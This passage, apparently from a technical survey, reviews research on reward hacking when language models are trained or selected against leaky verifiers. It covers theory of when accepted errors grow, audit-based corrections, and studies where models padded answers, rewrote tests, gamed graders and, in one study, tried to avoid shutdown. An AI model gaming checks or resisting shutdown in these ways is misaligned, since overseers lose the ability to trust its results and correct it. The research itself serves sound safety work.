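Zhou then replaced training with best-of-n on 120 programming problems, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as both generator and judge. Going from one draw to 16 barely changed the share of programs that passed hidden unit tests, from 27% to 29%, but the gap between that share and the judge's pass rate grew from 20 points to 59. Selection mostly replaced wrong programs that the judge rejected with wrong programs that it accepted, a severe case of the ceiling on resampling.

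The sizes of the two gaps can't show which method is worse, because the experiments used different tasks and models. But the inflation arises differently, since training changed the errors themselves, while best-of-n can only choose among errors the generator already makes. On a smaller set of questions, the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. Training was also less predictable. When Zhou repeated it with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed significant inflation and two showed none.

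Having the judge solve the problem itself helped in both selection and training. When an 8-billion-parameter judge had to write its own solution before assessing a program, the best-of-16 gap fell from 38 to 23 points. In training, Zhou used a judge that solved each math problem without seeing the candidate answer and accepted only matching answers. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. These results support the view that the verifier's robustness matters more than whether developers use it for selection or training, at least for tasks the judge can solve itself.

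### What average scores leave out

All these curves show averages over tasks like those used for optimization. An average can hide rare but serious failures. If one output in 10,000 has a gold score of −10 instead of 0, the average falls by only 0.001.

A filtered generator and a trained one can also have identical proxy and gold scores but behave differently on tasks where no verifier runs. Finding out whether exploits learned in training spread to other behavior requires separate tests on tasks not used in training.

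## When training raises the share of accepted errors

At the optimum of training with a KL penalty, each task has the same hacked share as it would under filtering. In practice, training takes many small steps, often with almost no penalty, and updates weights that all tasks share. This can raise or lower the hacked share, depending on which accepted outputs are already common and how many tasks accept the same error.

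### The growth condition

Moya and colleagues divide outputs into accepted correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and let *h*, the hacked share, be the fraction of accepted outputs that are errors. The probability that an output is both accepted and correct is then *p*(1 − *h*).

Correct outputs can increase even as the hacked share of accepted outputs grows. If acceptance rises from 22% to 50% while the hacked share rises from 9% to 20%, correct outputs double from 20% to 40% of all outputs. Reward hacking begins when the hacked share rises enough that correct outputs fall despite the higher acceptance rate.

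With almost any imperfect verifier, training can raise the share of accepted errors. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that if every behavior is possible, a reward is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Moya and colleagues ask when training actually moves the generator toward the errors that the verifier accepts.

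They study an idealized form of training that always follows the exact gradient, the change in weights that raises the average reward fastest. Let *v*_C, *v*_E and *v*_R be the gradients that raise the log-probability of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Training moves toward accepted outputs and away from rejected ones, so its direction is

(1 − *h*)*v*_C + *h* *v*_E − *v*_R = (*v*_C − *v*_R) + *h*(*v*_E − *v*_C)

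The hacked share grows if a step in this direction helps errors more than correct outputs. That happens when its dot product with *v*_E − *v*_C is positive:

(*v*_E − *v*_C) · (*v*_C − *v*_R) + *h* |*v*_E − *v*_C|² > 0

The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. Errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so the more common they are, the more training reinforces them. The first term, called leakage, measures whether learning to be correct also pushes the generator toward errors. For example, learning to sort a list makes a correct median program more likely, but it might raise the probability of a shorter, incorrect program even more, one that sorts the list and always returns the middle element. Leakage can be negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks.

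### The more common output tends to win

The simplest case has one task with one output in each group, and training adjusts a separate score for each output. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2*h*, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half.

The table applies this to the running example and to its harder version, in which the generator solves the task in only 0.1% of attempts. All accepted errors count as a single output, and training continues until the verifier accepts 99% of attempts.

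| Task | Hacked share at the start | With a filter | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% correct, 2.01% accepted errors | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% correct, 2.01% accepted errors | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.9% |

On the easier task, training exceeds the filter's ceiling because correct outputs start out more common than accepted errors and displace them. On the harder task, accepted errors start out more common, and training raises the acceptance rate from 2% to 99% while the share of correct outputs falls from 0.10% to 0.08%.

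In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) found the same tendency in GRPO. When two outputs earn equal rewards, the likelier one appears more often in the training samples and receives larger updates, so its lead tends to widen. In a simulation with three correct outputs, nearly all the probability ended up on the one that started ahead. When all three started equal, chance determined which one came to dominate. An output that rarely appears in a group gets almost no reinforcement. An exploit with a probability of 0.01% appears in only about one in 625 groups of 16 outputs.

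The result also depends on how varied the correct outputs are. Suppose correct programs make up 20% of the generator's outputs, spread over 20 different programs at 1% each, while a single wrong program that the verifier accepts makes up 2%. If training treated every program separately, the wrong program's probability would grow faster than that of any one correct program. A real network partly avoids this, because reinforcing one correct program also makes similar programs more likely.

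Moya and colleagues tested their condition in a small simulated problem where they could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of outputs. When the hacked share started at 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They then kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the rejected outputs, which changes the leakage. Hack bias started at 1.2 in every case:

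| Leakage at the start | Sum of the two terms | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| −1 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| −3 | −1.8 | Rises throughout |

The same verifier, error rate and reward can therefore lead to opposite results, depending on what the generator has to unlearn.

They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint that was correct in the last pair but wrong earlier, and previous training had taught the model to copy the hint in some cases. At the start, the hacked share (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) was 56%. After 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern, even though practical training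 only approximates the exact gradient. But the researchers had planted the error and made it common before GRPO began.

### Why the verdicts can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues proved that no method using only the verifier's verdicts can guarantee that developers will notice the growing share of hacked outputs in the training record and correct it.

In the median example, suppose two developers use the same tests, all with lists of odd length. One wants the median, which for an even-length list is the average of the two middle elements, and the other wants the upper of those two elements. A program that does either will pass every test, but it will be correct for only one of the developers. If the developers start with the same generator and use the same random numbers, their training runs will produce identical outputs, verdicts and weights.

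Moya and colleagues prove three results from this kind of ambiguity:

- **Detection.** The record is the same whether all accepted outputs are correct or some are errors. A monitor that raises an alarm in one case also raises it in the other.
- **Identification.** Even a monitor that knows errors exist can't be sure which outputs they are. For any accepted output, there is a possible definition of correctness under which the monitor is wrong at least half the time.
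- **Control.** No automatic adjustment to training can guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct outputs. An update that removes errors under one developer's definition removes correct outputs under the other's.

Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, because they would also be identical.

An older proof by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, uses the same idea. They imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. For every possible world, there is a mirror world with the same observed rewards and reversed true rewards, so whatever a strategy gains in one it loses in the other. If any kind of corruption is possible, every strategy's worst-case loss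 is therefore at least half that of the worst strategy. Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the robot extra information, such as situations where the designers have made sure the reward is right, or using quantilization, which helps when good options greatly outnumber corrupted ones.

These proofs rule out guarantees that cover every possible definition of correctness, but a monitor can still succeed if it knows something about the task. For example, a person can read a program that returns an object that compares equal to everything and see that it is an exploit without running another test.

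A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it limits how far the generator moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues show that if the KL divergence is *K*, the probability of an accepted error changes by at most √(*K*/2). With exact gradients and a penalty weight of β, *K* stays below (1 − *p*)/β, where *p* is the starting acceptance rate. At DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the limit on *K* in the running example is 780 nats, which puts the bound on the change above 1, so it rules nothing out. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would take a β of about 39, and the ideal trained generator's acceptance rate would then be less than half a percentage point above the original's.

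A filter that uses only the verifier's verdicts can't identify its errors either. But the share of its accepted outputs that are wrong stays the same on a given task, so developers can measure it once. If they check 200 accepted outputs and about 9% are wrong, the true share is probably within 4 percentage points of that. In training, such a measurement can become outdated within a few steps.

### Correcting training with audits

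An audit is a reliable check of whether an accepted output is really correct. In the median example, a single even-length test would tell the two developers' definitions apart. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training step:

1. Audit a random sample of the accepted outputs, such as one in four.
2. Count each error found as four errors, to stand in for those that nobody checked.
3. Estimate which change in the weights would make errors more likely.
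4. Remove the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, then move the weights in the opposite direction to what remains.

The fourth step matters because the same weights produce both correct outputs and errors, so a correction aimed only at errors can suppress both. If the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate, every error it removes is replaced by a correct output. The proof requires the correction to be stronger than the verifier reward's push toward errors, and assumes the audits cover every kind of error the generator makes. Random audits can eventually cover them all, though a small sample gives a noisy estimate.

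In the digit task, GRPO alone ended at 2.2% correctness. The model reached 97.2% with audits of every accepted output and 95.2% with audits of one in four, which took an average of only 72 audits per run. A simpler correction without the fourth step eventually did about as well but took longer. After five rounds with full auditing, its correctness on a separate set of prompts was 66%, compared with 85% when the fourth step was included.

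Random audits can fail if the penalty is too weak. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), using LeetCode programming problems where the generator could write its own test function and have the grader run it. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that already hacked in about a quarter of its training outputs. A passing program scored 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5, and an error caught by an audit −2.5.

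With random audits of a third of the accepted outputs, an error earns on average

(2/3) × 3.5 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = 1.5

This is still more reward than an ordinary failure gets, so training favors cheating. By the end of these runs, 46% to 56% of outputs were hacks, about the same as the 53% without audits.

The researchers then kept the same penalty and budget rule but first audited the groups in which the fewest outputs had passed. GRPO gives an error its largest advantage when few other outputs in its group pass, so audits help most there. Hacking nearly disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs, and the method used about half as many audits as random selection. It also failed when the budget was only a tenth of accepted outputs.

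The penalty mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. In a version that audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, but gave a caught error the same 0.5 points as an ordinary failure, hacks still made up 46% of outputs by the end. When every passing output in a group is an error, scoring those errors as ordinary failures makes all the rewards equal. The group then has no effect on the weights, and nothing reverses the reinforcement that errors receive elsewhere. The −2.5 penalty gives the caught errors a negative advantage.

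Scaling up the penalty to account for unaudited errors, much as Moya and colleagues do, also suppressed hacking. But on an arithmetic task, the resulting models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with targeted audits. For one of the two scaled corrections they tested, the researchers traced much of this gap to noise in the updates and to how that correction allocated audits.

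All these results assume the audits are right. If the auditor has weaknesses, training can push the generator toward them, and the auditor then needs the same adversarial robustness as the original verifier.

### Errors that many tasks accept

When a verifier is used as a filter, a gap in one task's tests affects only that task's outputs. Training updates weights that all tasks share, so a reward or penalty on one task can change the outputs on the others.

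This can reduce errors as well as increase them. Suppose a generator is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer on every task, and the verifier accepts that answer on a fraction *u* of the tasks. Let *V* be the average reward on each task. An accepted answer then has an advantage of 1 − *V* and a rejected one an advantage of −*V*. If updates carry over equally between tasks, the average push on the wrong answer is

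*u*(1 − *V*) + (1 − *u*)(−*V*) = *u* − *V*

If the verifier accepts half of the generator's outputs, training makes a given wrong answer more likely when the verifier accepts it on more than half the tasks, and less likely when it accepts it on fewer. As the generator's pass rate rises, the verifier has to accept the wrong answer on more tasks for training to keep making it more likely.

Li, Pandey and Chen tested this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a problem small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 weights learned to multiply single digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. On each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong two-digit answer, so its false-positive rate never changed. The researchers varied only how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44%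 of the time and had a hacked share of about 0.128, averaged over prompts. The results after training were:

| | Each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked share | 0.025 | 0.160 |
| Accuracy | 0.974 | 0.840 |

Training clearly suppressed the errors that only one prompt accepted. The share of the error that all prompts accepted rose from 0.128 to 0.160, which was within the margin of error. Across ten runs, its final share ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, so a typical run at this setting did not amplify the error.

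The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, often decided whether the hacked share rose or fell. These are the average changes from the starting model:

| Learning rate | Accepted on one prompt | Accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

Errors accepted on every prompt always grew more, or shrank less, than errors accepted on only one. Both kinds shrank at the lowest rate and grew at the highest. The main results used a rate of 0.001, chosen because it was the smallest that nearly maximized the verifier's reward. A rate of 0.003 would have given almost the same reward but a far higher hacked share. The contrast between the two kinds of error also appeared with GRPO, where the error accepted on every prompt ended well above its starting level.

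Li and colleagues tested whether shared weights caused the difference by training a separate copy of the model on each prompt. With separate copies, the number of prompts on which the verifier accepted an error had no clear effect on the hacked share, and accuracy was 0.959 even when it accepted an error on all 64. Compared with this setup, sharing weights lowered the typical odds of the wrong answer against the right one by about 63% when the verifier accepted the wrong answer on only one prompt, but made them about eight times higher when it did so on all 64.

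Training also does less to suppress a wrong answer if the generator gives it mostly on prompts where the verifier accepts it, because the verifier then rarely rejects it. In another test, the starting model gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every prompt. When the verifier accepted that answer on half the prompts, the rejections on the other half were enough to suppress it.

In the running example, this suggests that training could reduce many ordinary mistakes that pass only because of a gap in one task's tests. The object that compares equal to anything is more dangerous because it would pass the tests for many functions. Filtering would not change how common either kind of error is. This strengthens the case for filtering when a verifier has a flaw that works on almost every task, and weakens it when each flaw affects only a few tasks.

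It is uncertain whether large language models behave this way. Li and colleagues planted the errors in their experiment. A shared error there is always the same two digits, whereas a language model can use one trick in many different forms. Correct answers to different prompts also had little in common, while in programming a skill learned on one task often helps with others. The formula leaves out other effects of shared weights that were about as large in the experiment. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where the gaps in the tests differed from task to task, the rate of rewarded errors stayed flat during training instead of falling.

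A KL penalty keeps the share of accepted errors closer to its starting value, which can lower accuracy when training would otherwise reduce that share. When the verifier accepted each error on only one prompt, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 stopped training from suppressing these errors and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

The mechanism also affects which flaws developers should repair first. Li and colleagues built a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 prompts, one shared by all the prompts and one unique to each. One repair made the verifier reject the shared answer, and another made it reject the 64 unique ones. Although both repairs removed 64 accepted errors, accuracy after training at the usual learning rate was 98.7% with the first and 90.9% with the second. At three times that rate, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward was at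 least 0.973 in every case, so developers could not have told from the training record which repair had worked better.

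## What happened when models were trained on leaky checkers

Three studies from 2026 trained language models on leaky checkers, which accept some wrong outputs, and compared the results with training on a stricter check. Training on weak unit tests barely hurt small coding models. A model trained on logic puzzles learned to list answers instead of finding rules. In the third study, where models explained access decisions, the result depended on which flaw the checker had. The most likely reason the results differ is that weak unit tests have a different gap for each problem, while the logic checker and the worst of the access checkers could be fooled the same way on almost every task.

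### Weak unit tests for short programs

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang compared training with two test suites for MBPP, one of the sets of short programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues used. The original suite has about three tests per problem. The stricter suite, from MBPP+, replaces those with about 105. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems, 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty, and five runs per suite. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, setting the rules for judging it before collecting the data.

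The main model had 1.5 billion parameters. The weak tests inflated its training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on 292 new problems scored with the stricter tests, the version trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the version trained on the stricter ones. The upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set for calling it small.

However, training with either suite added only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+ problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain, so the result rules out a large loss but not a meaningful one.

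Accepted errors did not become more common during training. Programs that failed the stricter tests made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, of 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, and then trained both again for 800 steps. The share did not grow in those runs either, although a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected in the runs with the 1-billion-parameter model.

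A program can fail the stricter tests and still be right. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that had failed them, and found real bugs in 47.6% (margin of error 36% to 61%). Many of the others exposed faults in the stricter tests. In one problem, the task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters, and the answer key gives 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1.

The reward did sometimes favor errors. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stricter tests, so those programs received all the positive advantage. But the errors had little in common. On one problem where they kept appearing, all 55 buggy programs were different. Zhang also searched the accepted programs for known hacking tricks and found none.

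A small audit before training predicted where the errors would appear. Zhang had the model write 16 programs per problem and calculated what fraction of the programs that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of errors among rewarded programs during training. On the 77 training problems where the audit found a leak, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

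### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule from examples. Here is a small one:

- Train 0 has a red car and goes east.
- Train 1 has a blue car and goes west.

A correct answer is a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting directions with the true ones. It can't simply compare the answer with a reference rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. But the checker also accepts "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which gets both directions right without stating a rule.

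Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming the objects:

1. Keep the model's answer as it is.
2. Rename the trains and cars in the puzzle, so that train 0 becomes t1 and train 1 becomes t2. Leave the colors and directions unchanged.
3. Run the checker again on the renamed puzzle.

The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the renamed puzzle has no train 0. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret. It also catches lists that look like rules, such as GPT-5's answer to one puzzle, which required the train to contain one of several cars identified by name.

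Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to a range of models. Eight models they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368 and the larger GPT-5 only 4.

These comparisons are suggestive but don't isolate the effect of training. OpenAI has not published its training methods, so Helff and colleagues had to assume which of its models were trained with RLVR. Three of the eight models that produced no shortcuts were Mistral's, and they wrote valid logic in only about half of their answers. OLMo-3 7B and 32B, two open models trained with RLVR, also produced no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR, produced 13. Higher effort also helped GPT-5 mini find real rules. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, its success rate rose from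 8% to 44% as its shortcuts rose from 0 to 59.

Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renaming test. With the original checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Scores on the original puzzles then kept rising while scores on the renamed ones leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero. Each checker had only one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

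### Seven flaws in an exact checker

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V and colleagues started with a perfect checker and introduced one flaw at a time. The model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an AI agent's request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data involved. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of these features, so a program can calculate exactly which ones settle each decision.

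Another program extracts the features that an explanation cites. Precision *P* is the fraction of the cited features that matter, and recall *R* is the fraction of the needed features that the explanation cites. The true score, apart from deductions for excessive length or a misreported decision, is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

One flawed checker tests only sufficiency, meaning whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features settle it:

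| Features cited | Precision | Recall | True score | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Full marks |
| Two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Less than full marks |
| The three, plus five irrelevant ones | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 | Full marks |

Irrelevant features cost nothing under this check, so a model can get full marks by citing nearly everything.

Arunkumar V and colleagues measured each checker's **selection error** before training on it. They wrote test explanations, paired those with different true scores, and calculated how often the flawed checker scored the worse one higher, counting a tie as half an error. In the table, the check scores the padded explanation above the one citing two features, which is a full error. It ties the padded explanation with the perfect one, which is half an error, and ranks the remaining pair correctly. The selection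 error for these three pairs is 1.5/3, or 0.5. They also recorded whether the checker was lenient, scoring above the true scores on average, or harsh.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each checker. Its true score was 0.731 at the start. Where there are two results, they come from separate runs:

| Checker used in training | Selection error | Bias | True score after training | Steps without a learning signal |
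|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Tests only sufficiency | 0.209 | Lenient | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Scores only recall | 0.193 | Lenient | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks only the words "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.453 | Lenient | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | Harsh | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | Harsh | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | Harsh | 0.641 | 0 |
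| Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | Harsh | 0.865 | 26 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | Harsh | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | Lenient | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |

In the first run with the sufficiency check, the checker's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. Runs with the exact reward averaged 0.871. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and the number it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would have missed the problem.

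The checker that looked only for the decision word gave the model little to learn from. GRPO compares outputs within a group, but nearly every explanation contained the right word, so all the rewards in the group were equal in 137 of 150 steps. Flaws that rarely changed which explanation ranked higher did little harm, even when the scores were far off. The checker with a missing rule gave much lower scores than the exact one, but an error that lowers every score in a group equally doesn't affect the comparison.

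### How well selection error predicted the results

The audit distinguishes four outcomes. If selection error is low, the checker does little harm. If it is high, a lenient checker leads to exploitation and a harsh one to weaker learning. The fourth outcome, starvation, occurs when rewards are often tied, which a short trial run can reveal. The language-model judge was a useful test of the audit because its scores were too high at the start of training and Arunkumar V and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit it. The audit correctly predicted little harm.

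They also fitted a formula for the damage, defined as how far the true score ends below that of a model trained on exact rewards:

damage ≈ slope × selection error × fraction of steps with a learning signal

The slope was 1.81 for lenient checkers and 0.77 for harsh ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. But the formula was fitted to runs that had already finished, so this match is not a prediction.

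The formula failed to predict the size of the damage when Arunkumar V and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several other changes. In the first new set of runs, it predicted damage of 0.311 from the sufficiency check, but the actual damage was 0.084. Across ten comparisons, the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, against an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. The number of trainable weights and the numerical precision did not explain the difference. The audit still predicted the kind of outcome well, since harmless flaws stayed harmless and the model cited more features under the sufficiency check every time.

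Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage at first because its starting skill was low. More preliminary training on good explanations raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. Doubling the number of reinforcement learning steps without the extra preliminary training had no such effect.

Training on real security policies was also inconclusive. The task was so easy that even the exact reward gave no learning signal in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the flawed checkers caused damage distinguishable from zero. A separate test took the model that had learned to pad its answers in the original experiment and had it explain five real policies it had never seen. It still cited nearly every feature, but it had the highest average true score of the six models compared, because citing everything lowers the true score only slightly on those policies.

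More fundamentally, the audit can only detect a weakness in a checker if one of its test explanations happens to trigger it. Padding was one of the six types of explanation that Arunkumar V and colleagues wrote, and without it the sufficiency check would have looked much better. Ray's fuzzing has the same limit.

### Why the results differ

| | Weak unit tests | Checker that accepts lists | Sufficiency check |
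|---|---|---|---|
| Size of trained models | 1 to 1.5 billion | 7 billion | about 4 billion |
| Training steps | 400 or 800 | about 500 | mostly 150 |
| Does one trick work on most tasks? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the exploit or error grow? | No | Yes | Yes |

**Reachability.** A model can get its output accepted on nearly any task by listing the trains or citing every feature, without solving the task. A buggy program that passes three tests for one problem usually gives the model nothing to reuse on the next, so training doesn't consistently push the weights shared across tasks toward such programs, as Li and colleagues would predict. Gupta and Joshi also explain the conflict by whether the generator can find and reproduce the error.

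Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation most directly, because they changed the error while keeping the task and model the same. Their trigger words led to plateaus or collapse, while a persistent error that was practically impossible to exploit only delayed learning. Zhang did not try a trick that works on every MBPP problem, so the explanation is still untested for the models in that study.

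The initial share of accepted errors is a possible alternative explanation. Moya and colleagues showed that errors reinforce themselves more when they are already common, and errors made up only about 15% of Zhang's rewarded programs. But the two scores in the puzzle experiment stayed close for 250 steps before diverging, so an exploit can also grow from a low starting level.

Random wrong acceptances often do more harm than random wrong rejections, but the difference is modest. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added errors to the checker's verdicts while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Wrongly accepting 10% of incorrect answers lowered the model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 46.8%, and wrongly rejecting 10% of correct ones lowered it to 47.8%. Arunkumar V and colleagues cite an experiment on grade-school math in which wrong rejections did more harm.

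Their own results are mixed too. In the original experiment, misreading 15% of features did about as much damage as the sufficiency check, which had a similar selection error. The formula makes lenient checkers look worse only because it adjusts for the steps without a learning signal. In the repeated runs, however, the lenient checkers usually did more harm. Leniency also clearly hides the problem from developers. The checker that misread features reported scores below the true ones, while the sufficiency check reported near-perfect scores for bad explanations.

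The weak unit tests, the checker that accepted lists and the sufficiency check were all lenient, so leniency can't explain why the three studies disagree.

**Task difficulty.** Of the 498 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles. A model that can't find the rule can only get accepted by submitting a list. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that when models could overwrite their own evaluator, hacking succeeded most readily if honest rewards were scarce. Zhang's main model wrote correct programs about half the time, so it had plenty of honest rewards to learn from. Difficulty may therefore have contributed to the disagreement, but it isn't necessary for hacking. The model that learned to pad its explanations already had a true score of 0.731, and Phi-3.5-mini was damaged more after it became better at the task.

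Zhang trained the smallest models, so we don't know whether larger ones would find exploits in the same tests. Small size alone doesn't protect a model, since Egashira and colleagues saw a 1.7-billion-parameter model collapse. Among the GPT-5 models, the smallest produced the most shortcuts. Larger models may be better at finding exploits but also less likely to need them to pass.

**Length of training.** The puzzle experiment would have looked harmless if it had ended at step 250, and only the OLMo model with more training produced shortcuts. But padding appeared within 150 steps, and doubling the training in Zhang's experiment to 800 steps made no difference. Longer training seems to matter when there is an exploit to find. Step counts are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different tasks, batch sizes and learning rates.

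### Which studies compared training with filtering

To compare training with filtering, researchers have to sample the generator as it was before training and run its outputs through the same leaky checker. Of the three studies, only *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* did this. Zhang chose 11 problems with persistent errors and sampled new programs from all three original models. On 9 problems, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the original models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. The overall share of accepted errors was also at its long-run level from the first training steps, when the main model had barely changed. A filter would therefore have returned about the same share of errors and mostly the same kinds, which supports the view that training does what filtering does. However, Zhang did not run a full best-of-n comparison on new problems.

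Helff and colleagues compared training with two different checkers. Their experiment shows that the weaker checker caused the gap, but it does not show how many lists a filter would have returned. The original model seems to have written few lists, since its two scores were close at the start. On a hard puzzle, though, a filter that keeps sampling until an output passes could still return a list if the model never finds the rule.

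Arunkumar V and colleagues compared each run with exact-reward training and with the original model. In the original experiment, the model trained on the sufficiency check ended up worse than the unfiltered original model. This doesn't show that filtering with the same check would have been better. Selection error is the chance of picking the worse of two explanations. Best-of-2 filtering fails in the same way, so a filter would also favor padded explanations. How often it returned one would depend on how many the original model wrote, which the study did not measure.

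## Does a learned exploit spread to other behavior?

The models that learned to list trains or cite every feature did so on the kind of task they had trained on. How such models behave on other tasks matters more for safety, because if training turns an exploit into a general tendency, it can damage work that no verifier checks.

A tendency of this kind, held in the model's weights, is a disposition. In the median example, the program that mishandles even-length lists is a lucky error with no bearing on other tasks, whereas the object that compares equal to anything may be a sign of something broader. Three questions help to tell the difference:

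- Does the model also cheat on new tasks, especially with new tricks?
- Does its behavior stay changed when there is no verifier to fool?
- Does it go on cheating when its instructions say that exploits are unwanted?

Experiments often find that models that have learned an exploit also cheat on new tasks. The evidence on the other two questions is more mixed and depends heavily on the model and how developers trained it.

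### New tasks

In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the game into a programming task with two files, one for the answer and one for the test, and lets the model edit both. The model can pass by finding a correct expression, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test so that every answer passes. Training rewards any pass. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, shows which passes are genuine.

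Only two of eight models trained directly on this reward learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then had models imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had selected these solutions for passing the test, but about 1.2% of them, or fewer than 200, involved cheating. The models still hardly cheated after imitation, but reinforcement learning brought out the behavior in several. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

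The cheating carried over to HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests per problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on Countdown, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had rewritten the test, whereas on HumanEval the models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their programs, so they had learned more than one memorized edit. But the HumanEval problems had the same format as the Countdown ones and also came with tests that could be gamed, so the result shows spread only to similar tasks.

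Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues found a wider spread in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They collected about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained models to imitate them. The models then cheated in new settings. For example, they preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward functions, wrote ones that gave high rewards. GPT-4.1's behavior also changed in ways unrelated to grading, including fantasies about dictatorship and attempts to avoid being shut down. Not every model changed this much. Because the models were trained only to imitate deliberately chosen cheating, the study doesn't show how often reinforcement learning on an exploitable verifier would have the same effects.

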